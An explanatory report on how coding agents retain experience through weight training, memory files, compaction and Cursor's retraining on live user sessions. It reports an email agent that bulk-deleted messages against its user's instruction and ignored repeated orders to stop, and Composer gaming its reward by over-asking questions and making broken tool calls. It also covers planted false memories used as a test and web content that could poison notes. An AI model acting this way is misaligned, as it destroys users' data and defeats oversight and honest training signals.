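Shenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that occurred in 2025, after their model's training data ended. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depended on the new facts without mentioning them.

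| How the model gets the facts | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0% | 0% |
| The right article in the context | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The best training method worked almost as well as putting the right article in the context. But the comparison unrealistically favored context, because the researchers always supplied that article, while a real agent has to find it. Storing knowledge in the weights avoids this search.

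Training on the articles alone hardly worked, as with the passages in the SEAL experiment. The model must be trained on a fact in many forms, such as questions, paraphrases and conclusions, before it can use the fact reliably. Training an agent on its raw session logs would probably teach it little about the project.

None of these experiments taught a model about one repository and then tested it on later work in that repository. The two studies led by Shenfeld included programming only as an existing skill to preserve, and Composer 2 learned coding in general. The experiments also involved new facts about familiar concepts, so they don't test Byrnes's claim about learning new concepts.

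### Training a model to use its notes

Developers can also keep facts in files and train the model to use those files well, which is how Engram got its gain of 7 to 20 percentage points. Engram gave an agent notes that a separate agent had written about a collection of company files. The baseline and the trained agent had the same notes and the same carefully tuned instructions, so the gain comes from the training alone. The training questions differed from the test questions, and the reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost.

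The trained model still did better than the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. It had apparently learned general strategies, such as when to check a note against the original file, and not just the contents of the notes. Engram reports that training cost 5 to 30% as much as building the notes. Engram is a vendor reporting on its own method, and the tasks involved legal work, data analysis and company documents, not coding.

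Cursor trained Composer 2 to write better summaries of its own sessions. When a practice session needs compaction, the final reward applies to the summary as well as the code. A summary that leaves out something important tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely. Cursor found that this training consistently reduced errors compared with compaction by a separate prompt.

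In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained a small model to search a complete log of its own history. It scored 95 to 97% on a test of recalling old details, while methods that summarised or deleted the history scored at most 21%. The researchers trained the model for every method, so this gap is better evidence for keeping the log than for training. In longer research sessions, the advantage over summaries was smaller, at 8.8 points. A full log did not help in the coding tests of Salle and colleagues.

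This division suits coding agents, because the facts about a project change often and the skill of checking them does not.

### Why companies don't train after every session

Training after every session would be expensive. The changes from one training step of Composer 2 took up a few gigabytes even when compressed, while the line "Compile the C package before running the tests" takes up about 50 bytes. Smaller updates such as LoRA are cheaper, but the company would still have to produce training material from each session and test the result.

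A single session is also poor training data. Cursor's algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, but a user's session normally contains only one. The user may leave without saying whether the fix worked, or accept a fix that fails a week later, so training on the session could reinforce a mistake. Shenfeld and colleagues' method uses expert demonstrations, and they leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future research.

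Privacy is a more serious obstacle when many customers share one checkpoint. Models can memorise code from their training data. According to Cursor, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the benchmark's official solutions from memory. A model trained on one company's sessions might likewise reproduce that company's code for a competitor.

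Every update can also damage skills unrelated to the session. Nobody can test all of a large model's abilities, so the company would have to test only a sample of them and might miss damage that affects every customer.

Undoing one bad lesson is also hard, because returning to an earlier checkpoint discards the good lessons learned since then. The sparse method at least records which slots it changed, though later updates may have changed the same slots.

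A company could avoid some of these problems by training a separate LoRA for each customer. One customer's code would then stay out of the others' models, and the company could remove a LoRA entirely if it caused trouble. But a LoRA fits only the model it was trained with, so the company would have to retrain each one for every new checkpoint.

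## Released coding agents: source code, documentation, session logs and incidents

Training after every session is still impractical, so companies that sell coding agents mostly store experience as text. Zhou and colleagues reviewed both products and research methods and found that the products favour notes and harness settings that people can inspect and edit. They also found that evaluations still mostly measure success on individual tasks, which makes it much harder to tell whether the information a released agent keeps is helping it than to see what that information is.

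### What open-source agents keep

A harness's code determines what it saves to disk and loads again, so reading the code is a reliable way to find out what an agent can keep. Of the 13 agents that Rombaut examined, five have no persistent memory: SWE-agent, OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent and DARS-Agent. They save a record of each run but don't load it in later runs. Four are benchmark agents, and benchmarks treat every task as independent. The lack of memory is more surprising in OpenHands, because many developers use it for everyday work. It loads project instructions that a person has written but never adds to them.

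Five agents designed for everyday use do keep something, though what they keep differs a lot.

| Agent | What it keeps | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | A settings file and a stored index of the project's code | The user writes the settings, and the harness builds the index |
| Cline | Rule files in the project | The model, by calling a tool |
| Gemini CLI | Lines added to a file called GEMINI.md | The model, by calling a tool |
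| Codex CLI | Lessons extracted from past sessions | Two other models, working in the background |
| OpenCode | Whole sessions, including messages, tool outputs and costs | The harness, which saves everything |

Only Cline, Gemini CLI and Codex save lessons from experience. Aider takes its settings from the user and builds its index from the current code, so neither records anything the agent discovered. OpenCode keeps the most data, so a user can resume an interrupted session with its full context. But old transcripts are of little use for a new task unless a person or program picks out the relevant parts.

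Two benchmark agents also keep files between runs. Agentless saves intermediate results so it can resume an interrupted batch of tasks. Prometheus has a memory service and a database that maps the project's code, and it checks the memory before searching the database.

Source code can't show how often a model calls the tool that saves a note, or whether the notes are any good. One harness in the Continual-ARC experiment had a memory feature but never used it. Rombaut also examined only one version of each agent, and developers change these programs often. He left out Claude Code and other commercial products because their source code isn't public.

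### How three commercial products handle memory

The next table compares Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. It is based on Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, OpenAI's *Memories* and GitHub's Copilot Memory documentation. The size of Codex's summary comes from *Codex CLI Memories*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026), and Rombaut found in the source code that Codex removes old notes.

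| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No | Yes on individual plans |
| When it writes notes | During the session | After the session has been idle for a while | During the session |
| What a new session loads | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index | A summary of up to about 5,000 tokens | Recent facts about the repository |
| Who can use the notes | The same user on the same machine | The same user on the same machine | Anyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository, for facts about the code |
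| What happens to unused notes | They stay until the user or the model removes them | The harness removes stale ones | GitHub deletes them after 28 days |

#### Claude Code

Claude Code has two kinds of memory file. People write the first kind, called CLAUDE.md, to give the agent build commands, coding conventions and other standing instructions. The model writes the second kind, which Anthropic calls auto memory, to save notes about the user, the user's corrections, project decisions, and where to find information kept elsewhere. It leaves out anything it could work out from the code, including file locations and bug fixes.

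These rules follow Lorica's advice to store what is hard to rediscover, but they would probably exclude the lesson about compiling the C package before running the tests, because the agent can find the build script again each time, even if it wastes several steps. Anthropic instead suggests putting build commands in CLAUDE.md and adding an entry whenever Claude makes the same mistake twice, which requires someone to notice the repeated mistake. A user can also ask Claude to remember something, and Claude then saves it in auto memory.

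Each saved note has its own file and one line in the index. The 200-line limit applies only to the index, which reaches its 25 KB limit first if its lines average more than 125 bytes. When the index exceeds either limit, the harness sends the model an error with an instruction to shorten it, because new sessions won't load anything past the limit. The model opens the full notes only when it needs them, so it has to judge from a single line whether a note is relevant.

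Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes. Once a transcript is deleted, there is no record of whether a note such as "This test fails at random" was a finding or a guess. The harness does record when the model last wrote each note, which shows how old the claim is.

Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model reads them but may not follow them. It recommends a hook for any action that must always happen. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, whatever the model does.

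#### Codex and consolidation

Codex has built-in memory consolidation. Once a conversation has been idle long enough, one model extracts notes from it and another merges them with the existing notes. According to Vaughan, this produces a searchable collection of lessons, a summary of each past session and a short overall summary that later sessions load. In the version Rombaut examined, the small model gpt-5.1-codex-mini extracted the notes and gpt-5.3-codex consolidated them, ranking memories by how much the agent had used them.

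Zhou and colleagues describe the trade-off between early and late updates. An early update makes feedback available immediately but may rely on incomplete evidence, while a late one allows more checking but delays reuse. For example, an agent might decide halfway through a session that a test fails at random, then discover an hour later that its own edit caused the failure. Claude Code may already have saved the wrong explanation, although the model can still correct it. Codex would extract its notes from the whole conversation, including the discovery. But a second Codex session started right after the first probably won't have the first session's lessons.

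OpenAI lets users exclude conversations that used web searches or other outside tools from Codex's notes. This presumably lowers the risk that a false or malicious statement on a web page becomes a lasting note. Codex also removes secrets, such as passwords, from its notes, though OpenAI still advises users to review the files before sharing them. Codex can skip consolidation when a user is close to a usage limit, so heavy users may sometimes wait longer for their notes.

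OpenAI advises users to keep required rules in AGENTS.md or the project's documentation and to treat memories only as an aid to recall. It reports no measurements of whether consolidation improves later work, and the experiments with false notes suggest that consolidation can do harm as well as good.

#### Copilot and citations

Copilot's memory stores user preferences and facts about a repository. Several Copilot agents share this memory, including one that writes code, one that reviews changes and one that runs in a terminal. A lesson from one developer's session can therefore carry over to a colleague's session, which doesn't happen with the notes that Claude Code and Codex store locally.

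GitHub (2026) gives the example of a change that updates a version number in three files. The reviewing agent detects that the three numbers must match and stores this fact with citations to the three lines of code. When a later session starts, the harness puts the repository's most recent memories in the prompt. If that session's task is to change the version number in one file, the agent can use the memory to find the other two files.

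Before relying on a memory, the model has to read the cited lines. If they contradict the memory, the harness's instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. If they support the memory and it is useful, the model stores it again with a new date. GitHub says these checks need only a few simple read operations and did not noticeably slow the agents in its tests.

GitHub considered a separate service that would merge duplicate facts, resolve conflicts and remove outdated facts, much as Codex's consolidation does. It decided against this because of the engineering work and the cost of running the models. Even with such a service, the agent would still need to check facts against the branch it is working on, because a fact may be true on one branch (a parallel version of a project's code) and false on another.

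In a test of these checks, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. The agents consistently found the contradictions and stored corrections, but reading the code was enough to expose these errors. A false memory that two settings must always match would be harder to catch if it cited two settings that happened to be equal, because the agent would find both values exactly as described.

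GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) states that inaccurate context "is never used". The published mechanism doesn't justify such a strong claim, because it depends on a model following an instruction to check the context. In other experiments, models often relied on outdated notes that they could have checked.

The 28-day limit removes some outdated facts without a model having to judge them. Successful use may restart the 28 days, so a fact that agents need every week can stay indefinitely. A fact about a quarterly release will probably be removed before the next release, even if it is still true.

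Asking the agent to forget a bad memory only downvotes it, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, and permanent deletion must be done in GitHub's settings. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a new switch that turns memory off for a repository. The switch stops Copilot from reading or adding facts but leaves the old ones in storage.

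### GitHub's comparison of work with and without memory

GitHub also ran A/B tests that compared two versions of Copilot in actual use, one with memory and a baseline without it. The coding agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's developers can accept ("merge") or reject.

| Agent | Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Pull requests merged | 83% | 90% |
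| Code review | Positive feedback on comments | 75% | 77% |

The share of pull requests that developers did not merge fell from 17% to 10%. The gain for code review was much smaller. GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both results, so if memory had no effect, differences this large would arise less than once in 100,000 tests. The company gives no sample sizes, but with two equal groups, such p-values would require at least about 900 pull requests and 18,000 code review ratings per group. More would be needed if some developers contributed several pull requests, because these provide less information than the same number from different developers.

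The test is strong evidence of durable learning in a released product. It used ordinary jobs that users chose, while most of the controlled experiments used tasks that researchers selected or wrote.

However, a merged pull request is not necessarily a good one, because a developer may accept code that follows the project's naming style but contains an unnoticed bug. GitHub was testing its own product, and it did not report how many merged changes developers later had to undo, or whether memory reduced the time and computation each job needed. The memory system was opt-in at that stage, so its users may have had different projects and habits from the average customer.

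The result doesn't show that the agents kept improving, either. If most of the benefit came from a few facts, such as the build command, it would level off within days. A company could test this by comparing the benefit of memory in a repository's first week with the benefit after six months. It would need a group without memory in both periods, because the model and the project would also have changed.

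Before the live test, GitHub ran a simulation in which agents worked on old tasks and filled the memory store themselves. The company deliberately included many memories from abandoned branches to make the store less reliable. Memory still raised the precision of code review (the share of the agent's comments that are correct) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems that the agent finds) by 4%. These gains are similar to the small gain in users' ratings of code review.

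### Facts that agents discover again and again

Session logs can show how often an agent without shared memory repeats its discoveries. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) describes a study by the company Dosu of 107 sessions on the AI SDK, an open-source toolkit from Vercel. Claude Code and Codex worked on tasks from the project's pull requests, with no access to what other sessions had found. The study extracted 242 facts about the repository from the logs.

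| Where the fact appeared | Number of facts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In one session | 100 | 41% |
| In several sessions on the same task | 74 | 31% |
| On different tasks | 68 | 28% |

The last row best indicates what memory could be used for. The 74 facts in the middle row partly reflect the study's design, because both agents often attempted the same task, whereas a developer would rarely have two agents fix the same bug in everyday work. The share of facts that recur would probably rise with more tasks, since a fact that appeared once in these sessions might appear again in later ones.

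The most common fact was almost the same as the lesson about the C package. The AI SDK has many packages that use one another's compiled files, but installing the packages doesn't compile them. An agent that runs a package's tests without building its dependencies first may get a missing import error even though the imported package is present. Agents learned to build the dependencies first in 59 sessions (36 with Codex and 23 with Claude Code), which covered 40 tasks, or 82% of the total.

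In one session, Codex was adding a new model's name to two parts of the toolkit when its tests failed in this way. It traced the error to the missing compiled files, built them and got the tests running. Dolezal cautions that 59 is the number of sessions in which an agent learned the rule, not the number of identical failures.

The repository's AGENTS.md file already listed the command to install the packages, followed by the command to build them, and Codex loaded this file in every run. The rule to run the build still appeared in the logs as something the agent had learned. The file did not explain that skipping the build leads to a missing import error. Dolezal recommends a note that connects the error to its cause, but acknowledges that an automatic setup step could enforce the build. The automatic step seems better for a rule that applies to most tasks.

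Dosu sells a shared memory service, so it has an interest in showing that agents waste effort without one. It nevertheless reported that when it saved an earlier set of findings as pages in its own system, it found incorrect file paths and a claim that the cited source did not support.

The study also covers only one repository, in which many packages depend on compiled files. A small project with no build step would have no build rule for agents to rediscover. The totals also depend on how one decides whether two agents have learned the same fact. For example, "build before testing" and "missing import means missing compiled files" could count as one fact or two.

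Repeated discovery shows that a note might save work, but it doesn't show how much. If an agent needs only one extra command to recover from the missing import, loading a note in every session may take more computation than it saves. To measure the benefit, Dosu could rerun the 40 tasks with the explanation in a memory file and compare the step counts.

### An instruction lost in compaction

The best-known report of harm after compaction involved email rather than coding. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction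 in the process.

A screenshot of the conversation shows the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent continued, and she had to run to the computer it was running on to end the program.

Her explanation is plausible because agents in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, which used nearly the same instruction, deleted emails only after compaction. A comment in one of the commands also mentions a list of emails to keep. The agent had apparently remembered the task of sorting the inbox but lost the restriction on it. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in summaries of coding sessions.

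Compaction can't fully explain the incident, though, because losing an earlier instruction doesn't account for the agent ignoring the orders to stop that Yue sent during the deletion. The harness may have held her messages until the model finished its current series of commands, or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot alone doesn't show which happened.

Yue was also unsure about the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one. If so, an instruction to act without being asked would have remained in the memory files while the instruction to wait disappeared from the context.

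Yue's account has little independent confirmation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as she reported them and links to a single news article. Her posts and screenshot are good evidence that the agent acted against her instructions, but they don't include the summary that the model wrote during compaction. That summary would show directly whether the instruction was missing.

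Codex users have complained of similar failures in coding work, including one in which the agent skipped a required approval after compaction. Individual complaints like these can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happens, but they don't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many long sessions pass without trouble.

Yue's experience with the small inbox shows why a short trial can miss the problem. An instruction that never goes through compaction will seem reliable. A developer who tests an agent on a small project may not encounter compaction until the agent is working on a larger, more important one.

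Some harnesses try to reduce such losses. Gemini CLI was the only one of the 13 agents Rombaut studied that checked its summaries. After compaction, it has the model look for important information the summary left out. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk after compaction, so a rule in that file isn't lost if the summary omits it.

*What survives /compact in Claude Code* reports a small test by rulestack in which the main file was back in the context after all eight compactions. After two of them, however, the text of a skill was missing, although according to the documentation the harness reloads it. With only eight trials by one user, the true failure rate could be much higher or lower than a quarter. But the test shows that a product may not behave as documented, so a user who depends on a rule after compaction should check that it is still in the context.

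An inbox or a production database is safer when the harness refuses to run delete commands without the user's approval, because a poor summary can't remove that restriction.

### When a bug makes an agent forgetful

The cause of a Claude Code failure in spring 2026 is better documented. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about the agent to three product changes, one of which removed parts of the context, though not through compaction.

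Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so its reasons for earlier edits stay in context. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness instead cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was working on a task, even the reasoning behind that task was lost.

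The agent kept working with less and less information about why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug also made the servers reprocess more text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug passed code reviews and automated tests before Anthropic found it. It affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a test that runs from start to finish would not normally include such a pause. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

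Nobody could have identified the bug from users' complaints alone. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and on April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. That instruction lowered scores on one internal evaluation by 3%. The bug and these two changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. The models' weights had not changed, and Anthropic fixed the problems by changing the harness.

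## Released models retrained on users' sessions

Some released models change because of what happens in users' sessions. The clearest case is Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. In 2026 Cursor described retraining Composer on users' reactions and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a simpler model.

### The Tab model

Cursor Tab predicts a developer's next edit as they type. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing Tab. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

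Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing when it is lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

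The training algorithm uses each reaction to adjust the weights:

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

Here s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, π(a|s) is the probability it gave to that action, and R is the reward. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula works only for actions by the current version of the model, and after an update, the old reactions concern suggestions the model may no longer make. Cursor therefore had to release each new checkpoint and collect users' reactions to it before the next update, and these two steps took 1.5 to 2 hours.

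The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. If developers had previously accepted 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions developers would have rejected.

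The team behind RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, tried to reproduce the method on a model with 1.5 billion weights (*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, 2025). The model's average score for filling in missing code rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while a 32-billion-weight model from the same series scored 6.5. But the team had too few real users, so they used another language model as the judge, and the small model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly.

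### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does whole jobs, so its sessions are longer and more varied than Tab's suggestions. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Training on real sessions avoids the problem, and Cursor does it in a repeating cycle:

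1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its benchmarks, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts again.

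The whole cycle takes about five hours so, as with Tab, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is updating.

Cursor needs large batches to make progress because the rewards are noisy even with fresh data. Each session includes only one attempt, so a failure may mean that the model made a mistake or that the task was unusually hard. Differences in task difficulty average out only over many sessions.

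### The live test

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people who used "Auto", the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change after real-time training |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. But Cursor has enough users to measure small differences precisely, and an A/B test gives both versions the same mix of jobs. The result is good evidence that experience from users' sessions, stored in the weights, improved later work. GitHub's test of Copilot's memory found a larger effect on merged pull requests, but the two companies measured different things in different products, so this doesn't show that notes work better than retraining.

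Cursor's first measure, the share of edits that users keep, can also rise because the agent makes fewer risky edits. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. They keep 80% overall. If the agent stopped making the risky edits, that share would rise to 90%, but users would have eight fewer useful edits. The fall in messages expressing dissatisfaction makes this explanation less likely, though the share of requests that led to an edit would be a better check.

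### Two flaws in the reward

During training, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, so the model edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

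Tab's reward is also zero when it shows no suggestion. That suits Tab, because the developer can keep typing. It would suit an agent less well, because a person who has asked for a bug fix still needs it if the agent does nothing.

The other flaw was that Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made a broken tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of success, the expected reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call avoided this penalty by removing the example from training, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

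Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is less likely to succeed in live training than on a benchmark, because real users want their work done. A model that exploits a flaw in the reward also shows Cursor what to repair. But users or engineers have to notice the problem, and Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon for many bugs to appear.

### What one developer's session contributes

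The A/B test shows that the shared model learned, but not that the agent learned any particular developer's repository. If a batch contains two billion tokens and an average session has 50,000, the update combines feedback from 40,000 sessions, so a single session has very little influence on it.

Many sessions probably involve missing modules, so together they can teach the model to look for a build step. But if one project keeps its build script in an oddly named folder, no other customer's session will reinforce that location. Conflicting preferences may also cancel out. If one developer likes long comments and most others delete them, the next checkpoint will probably write shorter comments for everyone, unless the context includes a request for long ones.

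The reward also contains less information than the user's words. A memory file can store the sentence "Compile the C package before running the tests." This kind of training reduces a complaint containing the same sentence to a low reward for the agent's actions, and the model has to find the fix by trying other actions in later sessions.

One developer also produces too little data. If users normally keep 80% of edits, an improvement of 2.28% would raise the share to about 81.8%. To distinguish this from chance, Cursor would need roughly 4,000 edits from each version. At 20 edits a day, one developer would take more than a year to produce enough for both versions, while a company with 1,000 developers would take less than half a day. Training on one organisation's sessions is therefore more realistic than training on one person's, and Cursor says it is exploring tailoring Composer to specific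 organisations.

Cursor could measure how much a repository benefits from its own sessions by training on a random half of its eligible repositories and giving everyone the new checkpoint. If the agent improved equally in both halves, the gain would come from general lessons. A larger improvement in the training half would suggest that the model had also learned something specific to those repositories.

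Retraining doesn't help the session that produced the feedback, because an hour-long session ends well before the next training cycle can use that feedback. Until then, the agent has only its context and any memory files.

### From Cursor to Grok Build

Cursor has changed a lot since this experiment. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX rewrote the window for managing agents, but existing sessions still work, as do models from other companies. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the agent harness also remains.

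It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cursor did not mention it when announcing that the purchase was complete, and presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two companies could build together. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, released before the purchase, was trained in simulation like Composer 2, but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. When the model made a wrong tool call in training, Cursor also put a written hint in its context and trained it on the corrected output. Unlike a numerical reward, such a hint shows how to correct the mistake, but Cursor used it in simulated tasks.

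Many sessions in Grok Build also run on models that Cursor doesn't train. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models but agreed in December to keep them there. Users' reactions to an OpenAI model's edits wouldn't fit Composer's training cycle, which needs reactions to Composer's own actions.

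### Stored sessions and later models

Most developers of coding agents train on users' sessions more slowly, if at all. They store sessions and may include them in the training data for a later model. A session from January could then affect a model released in the autumn, and the user could not tell what that session had contributed.

The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Data usage*, GitHub's and OpenAI's policies, and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The terms of the user's ChatGPT account apply to Codex sessions, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

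| Company and agent | Individual users' sessions | Business users' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Anthropic trains on them if the user's model-improvement setting is on | No training unless the customer opts in |
| OpenAI, Codex | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in |
| GitHub, Copilot | GitHub may train on them unless the user opts out | No training on Business or Enterprise data |
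| Cursor | Cursor may train on them if Privacy Mode is off | The same rule, but Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

GitHub's rule for individuals took effect on 24 April 2026. It covers prompts, the code that Copilot reads and writes, and whether the user accepted or changed a suggestion. GitHub says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is merely stored on its servers. But code that Copilot processes in a private repository may become training data unless the developer has opted out.

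Anthropic keeps an individual user's sessions for five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on some conversations even if the user has not allowed it. When a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic receives the whole conversation and may use it for training. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that detect misuse.

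These policies cover what the companies may do with sessions, not whether training on them improves later models. GitHub provides some evidence that it does. After it added data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot to its training, developers accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub gives no figures, though, and Microsoft employees may not be typical users.

The rules exclude most sessions from large companies by default, although these companies have many of the private codebases that can't have been in a model's earlier training data. Later models will therefore learn more from individuals, whose projects and habits may differ from those of companies.

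Turning off training doesn't always stop a company from collecting code. Grok Build was a terminal agent from SpaceX's AI business, separate from Cursor, which later took the name. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that a security researcher found the agent uploaded whole repositories, including their history, even when the user had turned off the "improve the model" setting. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company switched off the uploads, and Elon Musk promised in July to delete the data, but outsiders can't check whether this happened. The incident doesn't show that any of the code was used to train a model.
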